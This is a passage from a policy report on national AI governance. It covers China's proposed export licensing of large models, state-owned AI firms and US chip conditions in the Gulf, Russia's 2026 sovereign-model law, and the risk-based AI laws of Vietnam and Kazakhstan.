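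For the most advanced models, the licence would cover the weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or inference. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

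The law firms treat model size and training on important data as separate entries, so a 2-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever data its developer used. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the impression that the size test applies only to models trained on important data.

### Why the size test catches models that the compute test misses

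No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The 10^26 figure also appears in American rules. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the most any of these Chinese models used was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models already had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

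The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). The parameters in use are the active ones, and training compute is roughly:

$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

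Take a model with 2 trillion parameters that activates 50 billion of them and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is only 9% of the compute threshold, though the model meets the size test exactly. The table varies the same example.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size test | Compute test |
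|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Met | Not met |
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 334 trillion | 1 × 10^26 | Met | Met |
| 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | Met | Met |
| 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Not met | Not met |

The compute test would therefore have little effect for now. The size test would have more, but developers could avoid it fairly easily. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters could be just as capable as one with 2 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects that some companies may design models to stay under the limit. Staying under it would be harder for Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

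The top-ten test would cover many models that the other two tests miss, but it is vague. According to ChinaTalk, the draft allows rankings by overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use, but does not specify which organisation's rankings count. A cheap and popular model might qualify on use alone. Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a model could need a licence in March but not in September if it had fallen out of the top ten by then.

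### What counts as an export

Whether the export controls apply depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xinhua reported the ministry's explanation on the day of the announcement, and National Law Review (2026) describes how it applies to particular arrangements. The table covers models on the restricted list.

| Arrangement | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
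| Foreign users reach the model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on large models |
| A "lightweight" version runs on users' own devices | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model itself | Licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
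| The developer releases the weights openly for the first time | Automatic licence |
| The technology is already public through an open release or a paper | Outside the controls |

A company still needs a licence even when approval is automatic. The ministry promises approval almost as soon as a company reports the export, but has not yet published the procedure. The licence requirement matters most for open-weight models. Anyone may pass on weights that are already public, but the first release of a covered model would need an automatic licence.

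The rules treat cloud services differently depending on who controls the servers. A Chinese developer that puts a covered, unreleased model on Amazon's cloud would probably need an ordinary licence, since the exception refers to the developer's own cloud. This would apply even if Amazon's customers could only send questions to the model, because the weights would have left China. A foreign company that needs a Chinese model may find it easier to buy access to a hosted service than to negotiate for the weights.

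### Registration already applies

Companies do not need the proposed licences yet, but since 16 October they have had to register exports of the listed technologies with MOFCOM beforehand. This includes exports that had begun but were not complete. MOFCOM lists four situations:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of the technology becomes a foreign person or company.
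4. MOFCOM requires registration in some other situation.

The company reports who will receive the technology, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. This registration is a filing rather than an approval, and it is separate from the CAC's registration of apps that call a filed model.

ChinaTalk links the third situation to Manus, an AI-agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. If the catalogue takes effect, the authorities could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, even if the company had already moved abroad.

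It is less clear whether a company must register before it publishes open weights. MOFCOM's form includes a question about exports without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases and to sharing within a corporate group. Registration has not ended open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the requirement began.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and China seems not to have published a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, both still describe the entries as proposals. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing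 them.

### Safety, industry or leverage

The ministry says the restrictions will keep AI under human control and keep dangerous tools away from people who might attack critical infrastructure. This reasoning is convincing for some entries, such as malicious-code generators, whose export the draft would ban outright. The biomedical part also bans the export of certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

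Safety is a much weaker explanation for the entry on advanced models. Open release is the hardest transfer to reverse, and TC260's framework warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Yet an open release would get an automatic licence, while a sale of the same weights to one foreign hospital would need an ordinary licence. A model's worldwide popularity and training efficiency are also odd measures of danger.

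These choices make more sense as industrial policy. A company that sells access through an API earns money abroad and keeps its technology at home. Open releases give that technology away, but they have won Chinese developers most of their foreign users, so the government has a reason to let them continue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say one purpose of the controls is to keep core technologies from leaving the country. Restricting exports of chip designs and solar manufacturing technology fits that aim well but has little to do with keeping AI under control.

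The rules can reasonably be defended on safety grounds. A company that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it can't do after handing over the weights. The ministry might also use automatic licences to learn about open releases early, and could withdraw a licence if the model turned out to be dangerous. Xi Jinping has described protecting intellectual property as part of national security, so officials may not see it as separate from safety.

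ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) attributes the October package as a whole to regulators' search for new leverage as other countries try to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, sees the draft more as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies.

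AI models would give Beijing weaker leverage than rare earths. A factory that needs magnets has to keep buying them, but a foreign company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it or switch to an American one. Beijing's leverage would come mainly from its control over future models. MOFCOM could slow or refuse the automatic licences for those models without changing the catalogue again, so the exception for open releases depends on the ministry continuing to grant the licences.

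## Control through state ownership and chosen suppliers in the Gulf and Russia

A government that owns an AI company can influence it without a filing system. It can appoint the board, approve chip purchases, choose which customers may rent computing power, and have its ministries buy the company's products. The UAE and Saudi Arabia govern much of their AI this way, with very little AI-specific law. Russia also relies on a few large companies close to the state, but in July 2026 it adopted an AI law that favours domestic models.

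A state that owns a company can change its course in one board meeting, while a regulator may need months to revise a rule. The state doesn't have to publish the instructions it gives as an owner, but they bind only the companies it controls. To govern a foreign chatbot or a private start-up, it usually needs a contract or a general law on speech and security.

### Who owns and directs G42 and Humain

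G42 is a state-backed technology group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Abu Dhabi created in 2024 to direct AI policy and investment. Microsoft announced a US$1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board.

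Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, its sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, and the fund kept 51%. The crown prince also chairs the fund and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which writes the national AI strategy and guidance on AI ethics. An official who acted against Humain would therefore be acting against a company chaired by the head of the authority.

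State ownership also shapes demand. On 2 November 2026, G42, OpenAI and the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership to use AI in planning oil production, logistics and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No AI law required ADNOC to choose these suppliers. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's cloud already handles government work.

The UAE's reasons are mostly economic and diplomatic. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, expects a few models to dominate the world and wants the UAE to supply countries that can't build their own (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Saudi Arabia hopes to use its cheap energy and plentiful land to become the world's third-largest AI hub, after the United States and China.

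### How much computing power is planned and how much is running

Companies measure a data centre's size by the electricity it can use. Both countries have enormous plans, but only a small part was finished by late 2026.

| | UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi | Humain in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term plan | 5 GW, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Next target | First 200 MW in 2026 | 1.7 GW in 2027 |
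| Latest known state | First 200 MW almost finished in October 2026 | Cloud services running, another 14 MW due by the end of 2026 |

G42 leads construction of Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*. American companies will run the computers in the UAE's most prominent state-backed AI project. In August 2026, an executive at Khazna Data Centers, which is building the site, told Khaleej Times that customers would get their first capacity that year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished in October. That phase is only 4% of the planned campus.

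Humain had two systems running by September, one with Nvidia chips and one with AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. It has since ordered up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips. The first 14 MW were due in the last quarter of 2026. Most of the rest is due from mid-2027, and 50 MW of it is for an American customer that Humain has not named.

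The 1.7 GW target for 2027, reported in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), looks very ambitious, since the whole 84 MW order would cover about 5% of it. Humain also wants to depend less on its shareholders for money and is seeking US$2.5 billion for a data-centre fund. Outside investors might demand more public reporting than the state has, though the first loans have come from another state fund.

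### The American conditions on advanced chips

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia makes chips that can replace Nvidia's, so the US government sets some of the rules for Gulf data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the detailed terms are not public.

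In July 2026 the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that advanced chips still need a licence unless they go to an approved organisation. UAE government agencies are approved, but state-owned companies are not automatically approved. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for 270 days, until about 10 April 2027 if the period began with publication. To stay approved after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or persuade BIS to approve them individually. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, are on the approved list.

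Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade in that rule. Its companies still depend on individual American licences.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is the one that restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and it also applies to customers from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Together, the known conditions for the Gulf are roughly these:

| Subject | What the United States requires |
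|---|---|
| Security | G42 and Humain must meet security requirements that are not public. G42 also promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain has vowed not to buy its equipment |
| Reporting | Both companies must report to American officials, who have not published what the reports contain |
| Customers | Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers |
| Resale | Re-exporting a covered chip, or transferring it within the country, generally needs a licence unless an exception applies |

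The customer rule has a size threshold. A data centre's supplier needs a licence if the centre will provide companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, at 16 bits, that gives:

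$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

A Gulf operator could therefore rent a few hundred H100s to a Chinese company without reaching this threshold, though the operator's own licence may be stricter. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so splitting a large order between them doesn't avoid it. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. Operators that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

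BIS said it would monitor whether G42 and Humain comply (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Outsiders can't check how well this works, because neither the detailed conditions nor the companies' reports are public. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the government to publish the requirements. Some American security officials objected to the sales themselves because of the Gulf states' ties to Beijing.

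The strongest way for the United States to enforce its conditions is probably to withhold approval for future chip shipments. Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, and the 2025 approval covered about 9% of that, so the company has good reason to keep BIS satisfied. But American leverage is mainly over who uses the chips, and the published conditions don't cover what a Saudi or Emirati chatbot may tell its users.

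### Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign data centres

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would allow "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil that hold data under another country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep data in Luxembourg under Estonian control. The Saudi draft has three versions:

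- Private hub: a foreign government operates the data centre for itself, under its own law.
- Extended hub: a company operates the centre under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government, whose law applies.
- Virtual hub: a provider in Saudi Arabia hosts its customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign state.

The draft would give up some Saudi control over stored data to attract foreign business. It is also meant to protect critical data, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*. Analysts quoted by Computer Weekly in May 2025 thought the draft might also help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips. That looks less likely under the current American rules, which depend on where a chip goes and where its users are headquartered, because foreign jurisdiction over the data changes neither. Saudi Arabia would still control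 the land and the electricity supply.

The consultation closed on 14 May 2025. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* predicted a final law in early 2026, but Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reported that the draft was still under review in June. The law does not seem to have passed, though the evidence is weak because the second source is a blog.

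### Russia's state-linked developers and its legal experiments

The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, the bank that develops the GigaChat models. Sberbank's main rival in AI is Yandex, a private company whose Russian business passed to Russian investors in 2024. In February 2026 President Putin created a commission on AI whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, according to the technology site iGuides. Gref's membership gives one of the main companies affected by AI policy a role in shaping it.

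For several years Russia mostly regulated AI by granting exemptions from existing rules. Under a July 2020 law on experimental legal regimes, the government can suspend certain rules for a named group of companies, in a specific place and for a limited time. Driverless trucks on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg operate under such a regime. A separate law from April 2020 set up a five-year AI experiment in Moscow. This lets officials test a technology before writing permanent rules, but it also lets them choose who gets the exemption.

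### The 2026 Russian AI law

The State Duma, the lower house, approved the 2026 draft in all three readings within two days, according to the technology outlet CNews. It became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July 2026, as the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) reports. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, and most duties apply from 1 March 2027.

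The law covers large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters that other software can be built on. It favours domestic models, which can qualify for one of two statuses. The table is based on *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the law firm Pepeliaev Group.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company controls every stage | A Russian company controls the essential characteristics |
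| Foreign components | The model must be Russian throughout | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | No such requirement |
| Ownership | Russian public bodies or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship hold over 50% of votes | The same |
| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | The same |
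| Content | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

Developers of these models get state support, access to government data and permission to train on publicly available copyrighted works. The government may also reserve particular uses for their models. Foreign models remain legal outside those uses, as the accounting and law site Klerk.ru points out, and the law contains no penalties. Models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027 can remain in use until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

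An early version was much stricter. It would have required phone sellers to preinstall apps with access to domestic models, and both kinds of model would have needed certification from the FSB and the technical security agency FSTEC, according to the news portal Rambler. The final law dropped the preinstallation rule, but security agencies would still have a role under draft by-laws that the digital ministry published on 27 November. Interfax and Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* describe the proposed procedure:

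1. The developer tests its model and sends the results to the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with a description of the model's components, training and computing equipment.
2. The institute tests the model through an API. It may send any number of requests on any subject.
3. If the institute's opinion is positive, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the papers and asks the security agencies to approve.
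4. A government commission decides.
5. The ministry adds the model to a public register.

This is stricter than the Chinese procedure in one respect, because security agencies have to approve each model. But a Russian company can launch a chatbot without either status. If refused, it would go without privileges and access to reserved sectors, while a Chinese company can't legally offer its chatbot to the public without a filing number.

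Under a draft discussed in October, the reserved sectors would be public administration, tax, health care, education and critical infrastructure. Customers there would have to choose a sovereign model over a national one unless the sovereign model cost more than 1.5 times as much, according to a column in the business newspaper Vedomosti.

The government says the law will make Russia technologically independent, protect traditional values and improve safety. Anton Frolov, a Sberbank vice-president, argued that a sovereign model reduces the risk of suddenly losing access to foreign technology. That risk is a reasonable concern for a country under sanctions, but it is much less clear why independence requires a test of spiritual and moral values.

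Industry critics doubt that many developers can qualify for national status. Timofey Voronin, an AI project manager quoted by CNews, thought the criteria, which were still under discussion, would exclude about 90% of Russian start-ups and companies making AI products. Kirill Petrov, co-founder of the AI company Just AI, said in February that only Sberbank builds a fully independent model in Russia. If that is still true, the price rule would mainly benefit Sberbank, whose chief executive sits on the presidential commission.

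The ministry estimates that complying with the testing rules will cost developers 498 million roubles over six years, or about 334,000 roubles for each of the 1,490 companies it says the rules might affect. But the cost items that Kommersant lists don't include computing equipment. Each cluster would need at least 1 exaflop (10^18 operations per second) for a national model and at least 4 exaflops for a sovereign one. At 16-bit precision, 4 exaflops is roughly the capacity of 4,000 Nvidia H100s, which Russian companies can't legally buy from American suppliers.

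### What outsiders can see and which older laws apply

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Company announcements and American export rules | The same, plus the draft hosting law | The AI law, draft by-laws and a planned register of approved models |
| Mostly hidden | Owners' instructions, chip licence terms | Owners' instructions, chip licence terms | Security agencies' reasons, special rules for defence and policing |
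| Older speech and security laws | 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime | 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law | Website blocking, data storage in Russia, criminal penalties for "false" information about the army |

Russia publishes the most legal text of the three. The Gulf states publish a lot about the size of their data centres but much less about who may use them.

Under the Saudi law, producing or sending online material that harms public order or religious values can bring up to five years in prison. The UAE punishes people who spread false news online. These older laws don't mention chatbots, but they give a provider strong reasons to filter political and religious answers, and a user who posts an illegal answer may also be liable. Russian courts already treat AI as a tool and hold its user responsible. In May 2026 one court fined a company 50,000 roubles for an appeal that cited non-existent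 court decisions.

### Where state control runs out

Owning a data centre doesn't give a government control over the supply of chips. The Gulf states need American approval to expand, and Russia is worse off because of sanctions. In October 2025, experts quoted by Rambler said that no Russian manufacturer fully met the ministry's proposed standards for AI hardware, and that only companies as large as Sberbank and Yandex could hope to meet them. Since November 2026, American rules have also limited how much computing power Russian companies can rent abroad.

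Russian developers can build national models on foreign open-weight models, and the leading ones are Chinese. If China's proposed export licences slowed new releases, Russian developers would have to keep building on older versions.

The Gulf's data centres are also exposed to war. Drone strikes in 2026 damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE and disrupted their power supply. Khazna's data centres kept running, but a state that concentrates its computing power on one huge campus gives attackers an obvious target.

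Testing may be the hardest gap to close. Neither Gulf state has a known equivalent of China's pre-launch tests, so a state owner may have to rely on what the company's engineers or its American partners report. The Russian draft assigns testing to a single institute. Even with unlimited access to a model, the institute can do little without enough people who know what to look for, and testing for traditional values could easily take up the time of those it has.

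## Risk-based AI laws in Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Russia's 2026 law sorts AI models mainly by who controls them. Vietnam and Kazakhstan had already passed general AI laws that sort systems by the harm they could cause, as the EU AI Act does. Both countries' laws took effect in early 2026, while China still has no general AI law.

### From first draft to the latest decrees

Vietnam drafted and passed its AI law in less than four months. A June 2025 law on the digital technology industry already contained some AI rules, but in late August the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft a separate law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ministry published a draft a month later. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on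 artificial intelligence* (2025). It took effect on 1 March 2026.

Kazakhstan's parliament adopted the AI law on 29 October 2025 and the president signed it on 17 November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. EY (2025) gives 18 January 2026 as its effective date.

The Vietnamese law leaves most of the detail to later documents:

- Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, covers classification, notification, labels and incident reports.
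- Decision 33, in force since 15 August 2026, lists the high-risk systems.
- Decree 401, signed on 4 November 2026, sets fines for the digital technology industry.

The ministry released a draft of Decree 142 on 4 February and gave companies only until 9 February to comment, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases draft guiding decree under AI law* (2026).

### Risk tiers, bans and duties before launch

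The table compares the two statutes using the translation from the Vietnamese government portal (VGP), *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the unofficial translation from Kazakhstan's legal database Adilet, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Low, medium, high | Minimal, medium, high, plus three levels of autonomy |
| Who decides the tier | The provider, using the prime minister's list of high-risk systems | The owner or possessor, using general rules for classifying IT |
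| Before use | The provider notifies the ministry of medium- and high-risk systems. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment | The AI law requires no notification or assessment. An audit is needed only for a voluntary list of trusted systems |
| Penalties | Left to government decrees and criminal law | Left to other laws |
| Security bodies | The law does not cover AI used solely for defence, security or ciphers | No general exemption, but "special state bodies" need not share data with the national AI platform |

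Vietnam's AI law classifies a system as high-risk if it could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or the interests of the state. A system is medium-risk if it could mislead or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

Kazakhstan classifies AI systems by what would happen if they broke down or stopped. That makes sense for software that controls a power grid, but it is an odd way to classify a system that rejects job applicants from one ethnic group, because that system does its damage while working normally.

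Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems has 46 entries, 25 of which concern aviation, according to the English text of LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). None covers hiring or border control, which the EU treats as high-risk areas. Only six entries require certification by an outside body, and four of those concern ethnic and religious affairs, such as systems that automatically cut off someone's benefits. Providers may assess the other 40 themselves, including self-driving vehicles, though the usual product and transport rules still apply.

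Vietnam's risk tiers apply to finished systems. Index.vn reports that Decree 142 does not require anyone to classify a model on its own, only a system that contains one. An October 2025 draft published by VIBonline (2025) defined systemic risk from general-purpose models, but the final law omits this definition. A developer can therefore release a very capable model in Vietnam without classifying it.

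Kazakhstan bans seven AI functions, including manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, and sorting people by biometric data in order to discriminate against them. Vietnam's bans mostly cover purposes. It forbids using AI to do anything already illegal, to deceive people systematically with simulated persons or events, or to create false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Vietnam also bans disabling human oversight and removing mandatory labels.

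### Three clauses beside their EU counterparts

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* concludes that Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU AI Act. Baker McKenzie (2026) also notes the resemblance but finds many differences. Three clauses show how much the details differ.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
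| Social scoring | Bans scoring people over time by their behaviour or traits, if this leads to unrelated or disproportionate disadvantages | Dropped | Copied almost word for word, but without the condition about disadvantages and with room for exceptions in other laws |
| Reading emotions in schools | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Altered: high risk, and the provider may assess the system itself | Altered: allowed with consent or where another law permits it |
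| Scoring borrowers | High risk when AI assesses a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud | Altered: high risk only if AI makes the final decision on a large enough loan | Dropped: the law lists no high-risk uses |

The Kazakh ban on social scoring is wider but weaker than the EU original. It omits the condition about disadvantages, so read literally it could cover a bank that scores customers on how they repay their loans. But Kazakhstan's parliament can permit any kind of scoring by passing an ordinary law, which national parliaments in the EU cannot do because EU law overrides national law.

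Vietnam also added a requirement with no EU equivalent. Important AI applications in essential sectors, which the prime minister will list, must run on "national artificial intelligence infrastructure". This requirement is closer to Russia's reserved sectors than to European product safety law.

### How a loan-scoring tool gets to market in Vietnam

Suppose a software company sells a tool that approves or rejects loan applications by itself, and a bank in Hanoi wants to use it. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. They go through these steps:

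1. The company checks the high-risk list. A credit tool is on it only if the tool makes the final decision, the bank acts on that decision without a credit officer's independent approval, and the loan reaches a threshold that the central bank sets. Assume this tool meets all three conditions.
2. The company classifies the tool as high risk and prepares a dossier. It can ask the ministry for guidance, but it is legally responsible for the accuracy of the result, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*
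3. It sets up risk management, checks that its data are suitable and representative, and designs the tool so that people can intervene. It also informs the bank about safe operating conditions and known risks, according to Dang and Le, in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*, a guide by two lawyers in Vietnam.
4. It assesses whether the tool meets the requirements. For credit tools, the company may do this itself or hire a registered assessor.
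5. It notifies the ministry of the classification through a national online portal and publishes the assessment results there, a step that VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) describes. The portal also issues identification codes for AI systems, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*.
6. The bank starts using the tool. The published procedure includes no official test and no ministry approval at this point.

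The ministry can inspect the tool later and suspend it if the company classified it dishonestly. The company must repeat the assessment after a major change, such as a new model or data source. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours if someone loses control of the system or there is an emergency, and within five working days for other serious incidents.

The bank could avoid most of this by having a credit officer approve each decision. Dang and Le explain that Decree 142 excludes a system from the high-risk list if a person substantively and independently reviews the decision before it takes effect. That is reasonable if the officer reads the file. An officer who approves 300 recommendations a day is probably not reviewing them that carefully, but the company is the first to judge whether the review is adequate. In the EU, a tool that profiles borrowers to assess their creditworthiness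 stays high risk even when an officer signs off.

Applicants get one fairly strong protection. If a high-risk tool causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the bank must pay compensation and can then seek reimbursement from the company. Rohit Kumar, whose company helps others comply with AI rules, called Vietnam's approach fault-based in an interview for *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Lam Le, 2026), but the law's text is closer to liability without fault for high-risk systems.

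The bank doesn't have to wait for all these steps yet. Under Decision 33's transitional rules, a listed tool that launches in December 2026 must comply by 1 March 2027. Finance tools that were running before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027.

### The same clauses without independent courts

The EU AI Act also exempts systems used only for national security, so the wording of Vietnam's security exemption is not unusual. In the EU, however, independent courts can decide whether a police force has applied the exemption too broadly. Vietnamese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, and the Ministry of Public Security runs both the ordinary police and state security. It is hard to see who could make the ministry prove that a system falls within the exemption.

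Decree 142 also exempts AI systems for the internal work of party, political, defence and security bodies from appearing on the public portal, according to Viet An Law. The Ministry of Public Security, which can run its own security AI outside the law's scope, decides which companies may join the highest level of the regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervised trials with reduced duties. This level covers systems that handle sensitive personal data or state secrets, according to VCI Legal.

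The broad bans carry a different risk because officials decide what they cover. Officials could use a ban on false content that threatens public order against a scammer who fakes a bank collapse or a satirist who mocks a minister. Two lawyers quoted by Lam Le think the vagueness is intentional and gives local authorities extensive enforcement powers.

Vietnam punished political deepfakes before its AI law took effect. In December 2025, a court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison for anti-government posts, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders. Lam Le explains that under the AI law, a company that fails to label such a deepfake properly could also be liable. Cautious providers will probably block images of politicians altogether.

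Certification can also make a questionable use look acceptable. Decision 33 covers systems that classify people by ethnicity, belief or religion so that officials can apply "administrative management measures". The EU bans systems that infer a person's race or religion from biometric data, with narrow exceptions. Vietnam instead requires an outside body to certify the systems Decision 33 covers. That body mainly checks risk management, data quality and human oversight, so a system could pass and still help officials single out a religious minority for inspections.

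In Kazakhstan, people affected by an AI decision have the right to ask for an explanation, but the terms depend partly on the user agreement, which the system's owner writes. The right may give people little protection unless a strong court or consumer agency can strike down unfair terms.

The laws can still help ordinary people, probably most in disputes where the state has no stake and least where a state body runs the system. The party has little reason to protect a private bank's faulty credit-scoring tool, for example, so a borrower might well win compensation.

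### Fines and enforcement so far

The EU can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover for banned practices. A draft of Vietnam's law allowed fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue in severe cases, according to VietNamNet, but the final text contains no figure. Baker McKenzie noted in a comment on the draft that authorities can't impose fines until the government issues a separate decree.

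Decree 401 seems to do only part of that job. Its maximum fine for an organisation is 200 million dong (US$7,830), according to VietnamPlus' *Fines of up to 200 million VND for violations*. The reported offences include using digital technology for prohibited activities and cheating to obtain AI subsidies, but not failing to classify an AI system or to notify the ministry. The start date is uncertain, since Báo Mới's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* gives 22 December and VietnamPlus gives 22 November.

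It is unclear whether either country has penalised anyone under its AI law yet. Enforcement in Vietnam is probably limited for now, since many older systems have until 2027 to comply. Vietnam's law requires the ministry to publish penalties on the portal, which should eventually be the best place to look for cases. In May 2026 the portal was not yet running, and VCI Legal could not tell which assessors had a licence.

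Kazakhstan's AI law sets no fines of its own. A companion law of the same date amended other statutes on AI and digitalisation (Zakonpravo.kz, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts*, 2025).

### Why they chose a European form

Vietnam's leaders had domestic reasons for wanting an AI law. Communist Party chief To Lam aims to make the country a high-income economy by 2045, with technology as one of the main drivers of growth. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) reported that the science minister called the law urgent because it would put Politburo resolutions into effect. These reasons do not explain why Vietnam looked to Europe for a model.

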